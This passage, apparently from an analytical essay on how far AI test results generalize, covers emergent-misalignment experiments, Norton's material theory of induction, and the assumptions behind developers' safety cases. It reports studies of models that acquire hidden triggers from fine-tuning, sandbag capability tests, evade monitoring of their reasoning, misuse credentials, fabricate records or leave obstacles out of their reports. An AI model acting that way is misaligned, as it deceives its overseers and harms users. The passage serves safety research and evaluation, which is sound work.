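The first result is the most surprising, since one would expect a rule made for medical questions to do at least as well on them as a broad rule. A commenter on the post suggests that the narrow rule needs an "if this is medical" detector, whose rare mistakes add a lot to the loss. Training scores a model by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word in the training example. Suppose the broad rule always gives that word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow rule gives it 0.6 in 97% of cases, but in the other 3% the detector misses the topic and the probability is 0.0001. Its average loss is then 0.97 × 0.51 + 0.03 × 9.21 = 0.77, which is worse than the broad rule's. Another commenter objects that models recognize medical questions easily, so the detector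 should hardly ever fail. The detector explanation is a conjecture that the experiment didn't test.

This is the best experimental support for the claim that training avoids unnecessary exceptions. It also shows why avoiding them doesn't guarantee safety. "Give bad advice, but only about medicine" was the safer rule, and training dropped the condition. Finding bad behavior on one topic is therefore a reason to expect it on others.

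### What makes the broad rule simple

The bad medical answers don't by themselves make one rule simpler than another. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* summarizes research suggesting that fine-tuned models adopt a misaligned *persona*, or character. One study found an internal feature for an "evil persona" that is strongly active in such models. If a network already has a concept of a bad character from its training text, "be that character" may be a very short rule in terms of the network's own concepts, and "give bad medical advice but be kind otherwise" may be a longer one.

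Two follow-ups from 2026 both found that earlier training matters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a small artificial setting in which the researchers controlled everything a model saw. As the share of pretraining data showing the behavior they would later call misaligned rose from 32.5% to 100%, the effect of narrow training on a difficult task spread further, with the effect on other tasks rising from about 0.20 to about 0.37 relative to the effect on the trained task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activations before fine-tuning which questions it would answer badly afterwards. They also tried various training schedules to find a narrower solution, but found no strong case of a run that fit the training data as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

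Others doubt how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models quickly, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were equalized, the models could switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned. So answer length, which no developer would consider part of the lesson, affected what the models learned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that measured rates of misalignment shift substantially when researchers score the same outputs with a different judge or threshold, and calls the reason for the broad generalization contested. The 40% in Turner and Soligo's experiment is therefore a rough figure, though scoring choices are less likely to explain the gap between it and the narrow model's 0%.

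### Exceptions that the training data paid for

Real training data mix good and bad examples, so a function with an exception can fit them better than a uniform one. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient if and only if the dish contained fish. A model fits all of these recipes only if it poisons the fish dishes and no others. The models learned such a condition, but they also applied it outside recipes. A model trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

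The same pattern appeared with insecure code, when the researchers asked their standard questions with and without some cue from the training data.

| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversations (GPT-4.1) | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | near 0 | 7.1% |
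| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations (GPT-4o) | near 0 | 0.41% |

In the first and third rows, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as Python text. In the second, it was a sentence saying that the user was preparing a class. That control had seemed aligned in 2025 because nobody had tested it with such a sentence. GPT-4o fine-tuned on the same data gave only 0.3% misaligned answers when prompted with the sentence, so the result doesn't hold for every model.

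Some conditions would have been very hard to guess. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, while instructing it to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. The instruction was meant to account for the odd answers, so that the model wouldn't give them without it. This mostly worked: most of the models said they were Hitler at most 1% of the time without the instruction, and nearly always with it. But some also did so quite often when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. When the instruction was "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the random seed. The models had apparently learned the form of the instruction more than its meaning.

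These results don't always agree with Turner and Soligo's. When Turner and Soligo mixed bad medical advice with good advice on other topics, the model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the advice was bad. The models and data differed, so it isn't clear why one mixture made the misbehavior conditional and the other didn't. A developer can't yet tell from the mixture alone which outcome to expect.

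### What simplicity can support, and how to test it

Networks project patterns to new cases, sometimes based on features their developers didn't foresee, such as the assistant's character, the wording of an instruction or a connection with the sea. Simplicity is still a reason to doubt that a network has learned an arbitrary exception that an evaluator names in advance, but a much weaker reason if the exception separates good from bad examples in the training data. Simplicity also gives no reason to think the network learned "be honest" rather than "say what graders like" until somebody has measured which is simpler for that network.

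A developer could adapt Turner and Soligo's method to test whether safe behavior everywhere is the simple solution. They would start with a model that hasn't yet had safety training and make two copies. The first copy would get ordinary safety training. The second would get the same training plus a penalty that keeps it unsafe whenever the prompt lacks some cue typical of tests. The developer would then compare how well the two copies fit the safety data, how far their weights moved and how much noise they tolerate. Finally, they would remove the penalty, continue ordinary safety training on the second copy, and check how it behaves on prompts without the cue.

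If the second copy becomes safe everywhere, training on those data favors the general rule over that exception. If it stays unsafe without the cue, the data don't distinguish the two rules, and the first copy's good behavior depends on where its training started. He should repeat this with several random seeds, since the results of the Hitler experiment varied so much between seeds. For a rule like "say what graders like", he could plant known grading errors in the training data and ask questions where the true answer differs from the pleasing one.

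A clean result on the tests wouldn't prove that the first copy lacks the exception. With a weaker penalty, Turner and Soligo produced models that gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made to their weights. The models had learned the broad rule, but too weakly for it to show in those answers. A developer can run the same check on his own model, but the check, like the rest of the experiment, requires access to the weights. The comparison between the two copies also covers only the exception he thought to build into the second.

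## Can facts about a particular model justify projecting its test results?

Turner and Soligo had to run experiments to find out which of two rules was simpler for their network. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), argues that all induction depends on facts about the particular subject, such as this one, and that no universal rule, whether it appeals to simplicity, repetition or probability, can justify a conclusion about unobserved cases. If he is right, an evaluator who wants to project her test results should look for facts about the model she is testing rather than a better general argument.

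A *local warrant* is a fact about a particular domain that justifies an inductive inference within that domain. Several facts about language models might serve as local warrants, but the best established ones justify only narrow projections.

### Bismuth and wax

Norton compares two inferences. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples do. Both have the form "some A's are B's, therefore all A's are B's", but chemists rely on the first and would reject the second. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a generalization while a huge number is sometimes too few. He thought anyone who could answer this had solved the problem of induction.

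Norton appeals to facts of chemistry. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which have no such uniformity. Some elements are exceptions, such as sulfur, which has several forms with different melting points. The conclusion about bismuth is therefore very likely but not certain.

Restricting the general rule to cases where the A's are uniform doesn't repair it. Nothing is uniform in every respect, and to specify the right respects we would have to mention facts about bismuth and wax. Without those facts, "uniform" just means "the rule works here". Norton finds the same problem in every universal rule he examines. For example, Bertrand Russell's principles for induction excluded action at a distance, which would imply that induction is impossible in any universe where distant objects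 act on each other directly.

He treats our judgments of simplicity in the same way, as depending on what we believe is producing the data. When a straight line and a more complicated curve fit the data equally well, we usually choose the line. But if the data describe growth, we prefer an exponential curve to a fifth-degree polynomial that fits as well, because exponential functions appear in the laws of growth.

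A warrant must also specify which properties carry over and under which conditions. Marie Curie and her contemporaries described the crystals of radium chloride after preparing only a few samples. Curie's sample was also in Paris, but that was no guide to other samples, and earlier chemists had taken a century to learn which properties of crystals carry over from one sample to others. Norton (2021), in *Author's responses*, accepts that Curie and her contemporaries probably meant only samples prepared "under comparable conditions". Temperature, the rate of evaporation, the walls of the vessel and impurities might all matter.

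### Putting the risk where we can examine it

Every induction risks a false conclusion. If an evaluator relies on a general rule such as "behavior in tests carries over to real use", she can only ask how reliable the rule is overall, which is very hard to judge. With a local warrant, the risk lies in a definite claim that she can investigate. If the claim looks doubtful, she knows what evidence to collect.

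In the strongest case, the warrant and the evidence together entail the conclusion. Newton showed that if the sun's attraction weakened with some power of distance other than the square, the nearly circular orbits of the planets would slowly rotate. Astronomers saw no such rotation, so the power had to be 2. The only risk was that a premise was false. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's guarantees for learning methods have a similar structure, because the risk lies in the user's choice of hypotheses.

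### Does this dissolve Hume's problem?

Norton thinks that Hume's problem arises only for universal rules of induction. If we justify such a rule by applying it to its own past successes, we argue in a circle, like Wesley Salmon's psychic who looks into his crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing works. If we justify it by a second rule, that one needs a third, and after a step or two nobody can say what the next rule would be. Without universal rules, this regress can't start. We still have to justify the claim that elements are uniform, but Norton thinks we do this as part of ordinary science, by citing other facts, which rest on further facts.

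John Worrall objected that the chain of facts has to stop somewhere, and that it must include a first step from particular observations to a general claim. *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules* (Kelly 2010) develops this objection. Before people learned anything by induction, they knew only their observations and whatever follows from them by deduction. To go further, they needed to know a warrant. But every warrant Norton offers as an example is something people could have learned only with the help of earlier inductions, so the first induction could never have happened.

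Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, replies that scientists can adopt a warrant as a hypothesis, draw the conclusion, and look for evidence for the hypothesis afterward. If they find none, they must give up the conclusion. Elsewhere he calls this an "evidential debt". He also denies that each warrant needs a more general one behind it, because results in a mature science support each other in many directions. In one of his examples, quoted in Skeels's *A Tale of Two Nortons*, astronomers rely on Newton's law of gravity when they fit an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus, and the planets' elliptical orbits are in turn evidence for the law.

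Samir Okasha reached a similar diagnosis in 2001. He held that Hume's argument works only if people reason inductively by following rules, which they need not do. He concluded that we should give up inductive rules altogether, whereas Norton keeps them as tools that work in some domains.

Norton's reply explains how a science can get started, but it probably wouldn't satisfy a determined skeptic. Someone who believed in grue emeralds could also build a system of mutually supporting claims, and no new emerald would contradict it before time *t*. Kelly says that a theory of induction can be good without answering Hume. An evaluator needs less than Hume's skeptic demands, since she can take chemistry and computer science for granted and ask only whether the warrants for inferences about her model are sound.

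Kelly also says that many philosophers think the deep questions arise when we know almost nothing about a domain, yet some conclusions still seem better supported than others. Richard Dawid has developed a criticism of Norton's theory along these lines, and *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* defends the theory against it. An evaluator may face a case like Kelly's when she tests the first model trained by a new method. On Norton's theory, she can adopt a warrant as a hypothesis, but she has no established reason to project her results until she has evidence for that warrant.

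### Warrants that hold but nobody knows

Skeels objects that Norton has two theories. In some passages, a fact justifies an inference whether or not anyone knows it, while in others we must already know the fact. Skeels argues that neither theory solves Hume's problem. If unknown facts can justify an inference, scientists still can't tell which inferences to make, and a believer in universal rules could claim that unknown facts justify those rules too. If only known facts count, we have to justify our knowledge of them, and the regress returns.

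Norton answers that his theory separates whether an inference is good from whether we know it is good. An inference is good if a true fact warrants it, but to know that it is good, we have to establish that fact. This distinction makes his position consistent, but a good inference is of little use to an evaluator who can't recognize it. Suppose two developers run the same 10,000 tests on different models, both models pass, and both developers conclude that their model has no dangerous trigger, but one model does have one. The developers have the same evidence, so neither can certify her model on that basis, even if one of them could have found a true fact that warrants her conclusion. Certifying a model requires that somebody has checked the fact that warrants the conclusion.

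### Standards as well as facts

Steel (2005) argues in *The Facts of the Matter* that the central disputes between theories of induction depend on judgments about the proper standards and aims of inference, which the facts of a case don't settle.

Suppose an evaluator runs 10,000 random tests and only the last one fails. If she had planned to run exactly 10,000, her 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.047%. If she had planned to stop at the first failure, the limit is 0.030%, the failure rate *p* that solves (1 − *p*)⁹⁹⁹⁹ = 0.05. The model and the results are the same in both cases. Classical statisticians, who judge a method by how often it errs over many uses, accept that the limit depends on her plan. Bayesians don't, because for any given failure rate these results are equally probable under both plans.

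Norton's closest reply is to Julian Reiss, who raised the same type of case against him. Norton says that the facts both sides accept don't justify using either statistical method, and that facts that would do so may not exist, in which case neither method may be justified. This isn't convincing for tests that the evaluator drew at random, because the random draw justifies the probability calculations in both methods. The remaining dispute is about what an upper limit is for. Steel seems to be right about this case, though the two limits differ by a factor of only 1.6.

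A more important disagreement about standards is over how much evidence a developer needs before releasing a model. Norton separates how strongly the evidence supports a claim from what we should do about it. Before the first atomic test, physicists had evidence on whether the explosion could start a chain reaction that would destroy the planet. Their alarm did not change how strong that evidence was, but it was a good reason to act on it carefully. Likewise, two evaluators could agree on every warrant for a model and still disagree about releasing it.

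### Unchanged weights

The best-established fact about a model is that its weights stay the same during ordinary use. This justifies projecting its behavior on a given input from today to next year, because the same weights, input and arithmetic always produce the same output probabilities. It comes close to Newton's limiting case. A developer can confirm that the weights are unchanged by comparing the file with a stored copy. Customers who use the model through the developer's servers can't do this, but they can periodically resend a fixed set of prompts and compare how often each type of answer appears.

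The warrant covers the probabilities of the answers, not any single answer. If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, that chance will stay the same, and one harmless answer in a test is almost no evidence about it. The warrant also applies only if the whole input is the same, not just the user's message. The input, the sampling settings and the servers' arithmetic correspond to Curie's comparable conditions, and a change in any of them can defeat the projection.

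Fixed weights don't even justify expecting a steady failure rate, because the rate also depends on what users ask for, which can change.

### Stable answers to reworded prompts

If a model responds alike to different wordings of a request, testing one wording gives evidence about the others. Not all language models do this. The models that Angell and colleagues tested were very sensitive to rewording, so in this respect they were more like wax than bismuth. But an evaluator can check whether her own model responds alike to different wordings of a particular type of request.

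Suppose a tester draws 300 borderline medical requests at random and has a fixed procedure write two wordings of each. The model refuses both wordings of 140 requests and answers both wordings of the other 160. With no mismatch in 300 pairs, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such pairs would produce one. This doesn't show whether the model will refuse the next borderline request, just as knowing that all samples of an element melt at the same temperature doesn't tell us the melting point of an element nobody has melted. But once she has tested one wording of the next request, she can predict with some confidence how the model will respond to another.

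This warrant covers only requests from the same source and wordings from the same procedure. An attacker will try wordings that her procedure would never produce, such as the jailbreak prompts in Chang and colleagues' study. A mismatch rate just under 1% is also far too high if a single harmful answer matters. She could lower the limit to 0.01% if 30,000 pairs all matched, but a few mismatches would show that the model isn't uniform in this respect. She would then have to test each wording separately.

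### Documented training data

A developer who knows what a model was trained on might project good behavior to the topics that training covered. This has some justification, because training directly penalizes errors on those topics. The Occam bound makes this justification precise for new inputs from the same distribution, as long as training measured the type of error that matters.

Going beyond that is risky, because a network may not divide its training data into the topics the developer has in mind. Dubiński and colleagues' model learned something about fish from its poisonous recipes, and the effect spread beyond cooking. "Recipes" correctly described the data, just as "a crystal in Paris" correctly described Curie's sample, but it was the wrong description to project.

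Knowing a model's training text also helps little in predicting which attacks will work on it. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, pairs of models that shared their pretraining text had only slightly more similar weak points than pairs that didn't.

Evidence of grading errors, of an unnoticed cue that separates good examples from bad ones, or of later training on something else would defeat this warrant. The developer could detect some of these problems by testing the model on fresh inputs from each covered topic, with and without suspected cues. Without such tests, documentation is more useful for finding gaps in the training than for justifying projection. For example, if it shows that the model never had access to a bank account in training, the evaluator knows to test that condition. Outside evaluators often can't do even this, because developers of leading models rarely publish their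 full training data.

### Earlier versions of the model

Developers often have years of experience with a model's predecessors. Projecting from those predecessors to the new model requires that its training be similar to theirs in the respects that matter, and nobody has a good measure of this similarity.

Chang and colleagues studied two models that differed only in the random seed, an unusually favorable case for projecting results from one model to another. Even there, similar training justified projecting roughly how vulnerable the second model would be, but not where it would be vulnerable.

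Commercial successors differ from their predecessors in more than the random seed. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, 11 of the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues tracked changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Some behaviors change far more. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Projecting the older model's rate would have greatly overestimated the newer model's.

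A new training method, new tools or a deliberate attempt to correct a behavior should make a developer doubt that the old results still apply. The developer can still use them as a list of behaviors to test for.

### How past projections have turned out

Few published studies compare projections with what happened after release. The most detailed, by Williams and colleagues (2026), supports moderate confidence in forecasts of common misbehavior in chat. Most of its forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate seen after release.

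In the six GPT-5.4 categories described earlier, assuming GPT-5.2's rate would have been wrong by a factor of at most 3.2, while the simulation's worst error was a factor of 21. The simulation did better where behavior changed a lot. A developer could make both forecasts and investigate the categories where they differ widely.

Projections from artificial tests have a worse record. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, so anyone projecting the test scores would have been too pessimistic about every model.

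A good forecasting record is weaker evidence for the next forecast than it looks. Norton points out that a method's reliability depends on the world as well as on the method. For example, no method will reliably beat a casino, because the casino designs its games to prevent it. He adds that we can't show that a method will stay reliable just by citing its past reliability, because that would be the circular argument Hume described. The 60 forecasts by Williams and colleagues covered only three releases of one company's product. If forecasts for the same release tend to succeed or fail together, the record is closer to three results than to 60. Even if we count all three releases as successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives only a 4/5 chance of success on the next one.

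A good forecasting record is stronger evidence if we know why the method worked. Williams and colleagues' forecasts depend on two conditions: next month's conversations must resemble last month's, and the simulation must treat the model as the real product does. The first held fairly well over the period they studied, and most of the larger errors came from failures of the second. A developer can check both conditions again for the next model. If people start using that model for a new type of work, the first condition fails, and the good record gives little reason to trust the forecast.

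There is no useful record for very rare failures. Suppose a developer projects one catastrophic failure in a billion uses, and the true rate is ten times higher. After ten million uses, there is only about a 10% chance that a catastrophic failure has happened, so the projection would usually appear to have held.

### Models that change every few months

One objection to relying on local warrants for AI models is that the facts behind them don't last long enough. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 about three months after GPT-5.2, so an evaluator has a few months to check her hypotheses about a model before she has to start again with its successor. By contrast, the law of conservation of energy has gained support for well over a century. Norton describes a lecture from the 1860s in which Hermann von Helmholtz discussed falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and batteries, and showed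 in each case that energy lost in one form reappeared in another. Electrical theory, relativity and quantum mechanics later added evidence for the same law.

The objection is right about the facts that are easiest to check. Evaluators have to reconfirm the identity of the weights and the model's stability under rewording for each version. Much of this work can be automated, which makes it manageable, but it has to be done before release.

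Facts about how training works could last longer. Norton notes that before Antoine Lavoisier and modern chemistry, people struggled to know which properties of a substance would be the same in every sample. Once chemists could tell elements and compounds from mixtures, they had a warrant for generalizing from samples of any element or compound, including undiscovered ones. A similar fact about models might be that a certain way of training never produces a certain type of trigger. Nobody seems to have established such a fact for the models now in use.

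The lasting facts found so far mostly count against projecting a model's test results. Narrow training on bad examples can change behavior on unrelated topics, and a new random seed can change where a model is weak. These facts are a good reason to test each model, just as wax being a mixture is a reason to test every batch.

Developers could also keep these facts useful for longer by replacing models less often. Suppose a model handles a million requests a day, its users' needs stay much the same, and its developer would notice any serious failure. After 90 days without one, the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious failures is about one in 30 million requests, and after a year without one it is about one in 120 million. If the developer replaces the model after 90 days, the new model starts with only its own tests and whatever evidence carries over from the old one.

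## Which assumptions do published AI safety arguments make?

With most new models, developers publish a safety report, or system card, in which they describe their tests and draw conclusions about how the model will behave in use. The summaries of these reports often give the results and the conclusion without the assumption that connects them.

The assumption needed to get from test results to a safety claim depends on the claim. A company that claims its model *cannot* do something dangerous assumes that its testers brought out the best the model could do, while a company that claims its model *will not* do something assumes that good behavior in tests carries over to untested situations. In 2026 OpenAI's leading models became capable enough that the company could no longer make some of the "cannot" claims, so its safety arguments now depend more on "will not" claims and on safeguards around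 the model.

### From a score to a conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a general method for finding missing assumptions. They take it from validity theory, which studies what people may conclude from psychological and educational tests. If *M* is a measurement, *I* is the conclusion someone wants to draw and *A* stands for the assumptions it needs, then

*M* ∧ *A* → *I*,

which means that *M* and *A* together imply *I*. The method has four steps. An evaluator states exactly what she wants to conclude, lists the assumptions that would make it follow, collects evidence for and against each one, and narrows her conclusion to what the evidence supports. She then checks the narrower conclusion in the same way.

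Suppose a model refuses 9,990 of 10,000 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Concluding that it would refuse about 99.9% of new requests collected in the same way is a *generalization* inference. This inference requires conditions like those behind the 3/*n* bound, such as random sampling.

In an *extrapolation* inference, the evaluator concludes that the model would do about as well on requests from other relevant sources, such as other benchmarks or other languages. This mainly requires that the score stay about the same when the source changes. She can check this on several sources, but not on all of them.

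A *conceptualization* inference goes from benchmark results to a general property, such as "this model is harmless". More tests of the same type can't justify this inference, because it depends partly on what "harmless" means. The benchmark's requests have to cover the main types of harm, the grades have to reflect real harm, and refusing requests has to be most of what we mean by "harmless". A model that refuses every request in the benchmark but deletes a customer's files without asking isn't harmless in the usual sense.

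Freiesleben and Zezulka compare an inference to a bridge with several spans, an image they take from the validity theorist Michael Kane. If one span fails, the inference may fail even though the others are sound, so they advise looking for the weakest span.

Freiesleben and Zezulka try the method on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that researchers long used to measure progress in image recognition. Models did 11% to 14% worse on new photographs that Recht and colleagues collected in the same way, so exact scores were unreliable even on very similar data. But the models' ranking held on the new photographs and on several other image benchmarks. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that a model that beats another on ImageNet will probably beat it on other image tasks too, and that its error rate on ImageNet is a poor guide to its error rate elsewhere. The ranking is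 enough for choosing between two models, but deciding whether either is safe to release requires the error rate.

### What a safety case has to contain

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

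Under this definition, a safety case needs more than a list of passed tests. The developer also has to explain why the tests support the conclusion, and that explanation has to include an inductive assumption. She also has to state the context, which determines which untested inputs matter. A good safety case for a chatbot without tools doesn't cover the same model with access to a bank account.

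The context can also change which claim a safety argument needs. Someone worried that a model might scheme can argue that it is unable to scheme or to do serious harm by scheming, that controls would stop it if it tried, or that it is aligned with its developers and wouldn't try.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody saw at the level below. This is a problem of induction, because AI developers can rely much less on what they learned from earlier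 models than aircraft engineers can on what they learned from earlier aircraft.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

Let *s*(*x*) be the share of attempts in which a model succeeds at a dangerous task when people use method *x*. A method includes the prompt, the tools they give the model and any further training. For safety purposes, the model counts as unable to do the task if *s*(*x*) is negligible for every method that the people we are worried about could use.

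Testers try some methods and record the best result. This is a lower limit on what the model can do, since someone else might find a better method, but a safety claim needs an upper limit. Random sampling doesn't provide one, because it estimates the average result, and a determined user looks for the method that works best.

Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss an inference with the same structure. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams used survey data on about 4,200 families to try to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out at age 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for a parent's layoff. To conclude from these scores that nobody can predict such things, we must assume that the teams tried a wide enough range of methods on enough data, and that the survey recorded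 the facts that matter.

There were good reasons to doubt both. The data had about three times as many variables as families. When researchers later interviewed 40 of the teenagers and their families, they found influences that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong support network outside her immediate family. Another team predicted the hourly wages of people in their forties with a score of 0.53. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore make only the weaker claim that prediction is likely to be poor with the data typically available. The equivalent claim about an AI model is that its testers couldn't get it to do something with the tools and time they had.

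One advantage of "cannot" claims is that an evaluator can extend them to many inputs she hasn't tried, because a model that fails at the easy parts of a task will almost certainly fail at the whole. This inference is strong if the model falls far short, and weak if it is close to succeeding, because better instructions might then be enough for it to succeed.

OpenAI uses such claims to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High level of capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical level, which could open up new ones. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. If testers underestimate a model's capabilities, OpenAI may release it with too little protection.

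thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusions about its two latest models. Both meet the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry. Astra also reaches High for AI self-improvement, while Sol doesn't. The claim about Sol relies on five tests, such as finding out why a research experiment failed and speeding up the training of a small language model. thezvi thinks these tests are too few for a clear picture but good enough together with experience from internal use. That experience is useful evidence because OpenAI's researchers want the model to be good at research and have every reason to look for better ways of using it. Hardly anyone outside a test has the same motive to find out how much a model could help with a biological weapon.

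The biological results were harder to interpret. OpenAI's tests showed a slight decline from the earlier GPT-6 Astra at the High level and a small gain at the Critical level. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements in its own evaluation. thezvi suspects that the model detected it was being tested and did worse than it could have, though differences between the tests may explain the disagreement just as well. But a failed test supports a "cannot" claim only if the model was using its full ability. OpenAI's 2025 framework listed *sandbagging*, or intentional underperformance, as a capability the company was still learning how to evaluate.

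Even if a model isn't sandbagging, its testers may use it badly. Anthropic's Opus 5 failed some experiments because of faults such as sitting idle for eight hours of a 24-hour study. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi objects that no smart user would let this happen without stepping in or changing the instructions. The faults are good evidence of how Opus 5 performs alone, but much weaker evidence of the most a skilled person could do with it.

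### Claims that a model will not do something

"Will not" claims have no comparable ordering by difficulty. A model that behaves well when little is at stake may not behave well when a lot is. A developer who makes such a claim needs another reason to expect good behavior to carry over, most commonly that the new model resembles an old one.

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its argument about misalignment on a comparison with another model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. As thezvi reports, it rated the risk from Opus 5 "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

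The strength of this argument depends on why Fable 5 was low-risk. If Fable 5 couldn't do much damage, a model that is no more capable overall probably can't either. It could still be better at the particular skills that matter, such as acting covertly, and Anthropic's summary mentions the covert capabilities it observed in Opus 5. But if Fable 5 could have done damage and had no tendency to, comparing capabilities gives no reassurance about Opus 5's tendencies. The argument then depends on the alignment tests and the assumption that they would have revealed a difference between the two models.

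Comparing each model only with the one before it can miss small increases in failure rate that add up. Suppose an old model fails 1% of alignment tests and a new one fails 1.2%, and the evaluator gives each model 10,000 tests. The difference has a standard error of about 0.15 points, so she usually couldn't distinguish it from chance. If each of four successive models were worse than the last by the same factor, the failure rate would rise to 1.2⁴ × 1%, or about 2.1%, although each comparison would more likely than not have missed the change. She can guard against this by also comparing each model with much older ones, as Anthropic did when it rated Opus 5 riskier than the models before Mythos Preview.

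Some claims only compare models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but fell short of recent models from its more capable Opus and Mythos classes. To project this result to real use, we have to assume only that the ranking carries over. Rankings have carried over before, on ImageNet and in OpenAI's test of whether models respect warnings. But we can't infer from the ranking how often either Sonnet model misbehaves.

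OpenAI made a similar comparison for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which thezvi quotes. Both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports on their work. Concluding that they will behave about as well in use requires assuming that the tests measure the new models as accurately as the old one. OpenAI's findings cast doubt on this assumption, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. thezvi therefore thinks that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. He may be right, but models can also behave worse in tests than in use, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

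After finding that both models had become easier to jailbreak, the company also changed when they refuse high-risk requests. Good test results after such a change are evidence of how the models will respond to other attacks only if the testers used attacks that played no part in making the change.

In its December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI writes that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so the company has to rely on proxies. It says that how well these proxies carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central research question. It also warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next.

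One of OpenAI's methods is to search for misbehavior by giving AI agents large amounts of computing power to change tasks and environments, watch how a model responds, and try again. They have caught models using other people's credentials and making up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make these searches a core source of evidence for its safety cases. A search that finds nothing supports the claim that this searcher, with this much computing power, couldn't make the model misbehave. The evaluator must still make the assumption behind "cannot" claims, that nobody else would have found much more.

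### Four claims for an outside assessor

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organizations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will examine. Subversion here means that a model covertly works against its developers' intentions.

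- Nothing in training rewarded a model for subversion.
- Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, don't bring it out.
- No model has tried it while OpenAI's own staff were using it.
- If a model reasoned its way to subversion, that reasoning could be detected.

Together, these claims give better support than test scores alone for predicting that the model won't subvert its developers after release, though none of them is itself such a prediction. The claim about training concerns a cause of the model's behavior, so it could serve as a local warrant. The claim about detectable reasoning gives weight to the clean record in tests and internal use, because an assessor learns little from finding no subversion if she would have missed it anyway.

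Even if all four were true, the assessor would also have to assume that subversion doesn't arise as a side effect of training for something else. Narrow training on insecure code made models misaligned in unrelated conversations, although nothing in that training rewarded the wider misbehavior. There is also some evidence against the claim about detectable reasoning: thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

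### Relying on safeguards instead

A developer can avoid some of these assumptions by arguing that the model couldn't do serious harm even if it tried. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI writes that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It therefore trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates them in sandboxes and monitors them.

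OpenAI's September guidelines take the same approach. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they cover containment and monitoring as well as alignment training. For example, they recommend a system that can automatically pause a training run when it detects a misaligned action, and a limit on how often a model recognizes tests, beyond which the developer must stop and investigate or otherwise block the run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of models inside or outside the company.

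Containment also depends on an inductive assumption. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes, but a sandbox that holds them may not hold a stronger model. The company made a similar projection in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it assessed behavior and checked its safeguards in smaller runs. This is safer than starting the large run at once, but smaller runs can't reveal a behavior that appears only at the larger scale.

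OpenAI also notes that alignment matters more as models gain broader access. A developer can keep a model off the internet during training, but many customers want a model that can use the internet. The developer therefore depends most on "will not" claims after deployment, when it no longer chooses the model's inputs.

The table lists the assumptions behind the main claims.

| Assumption | Who relies on it | Support given | What would refute it |
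|---|---|---|---|
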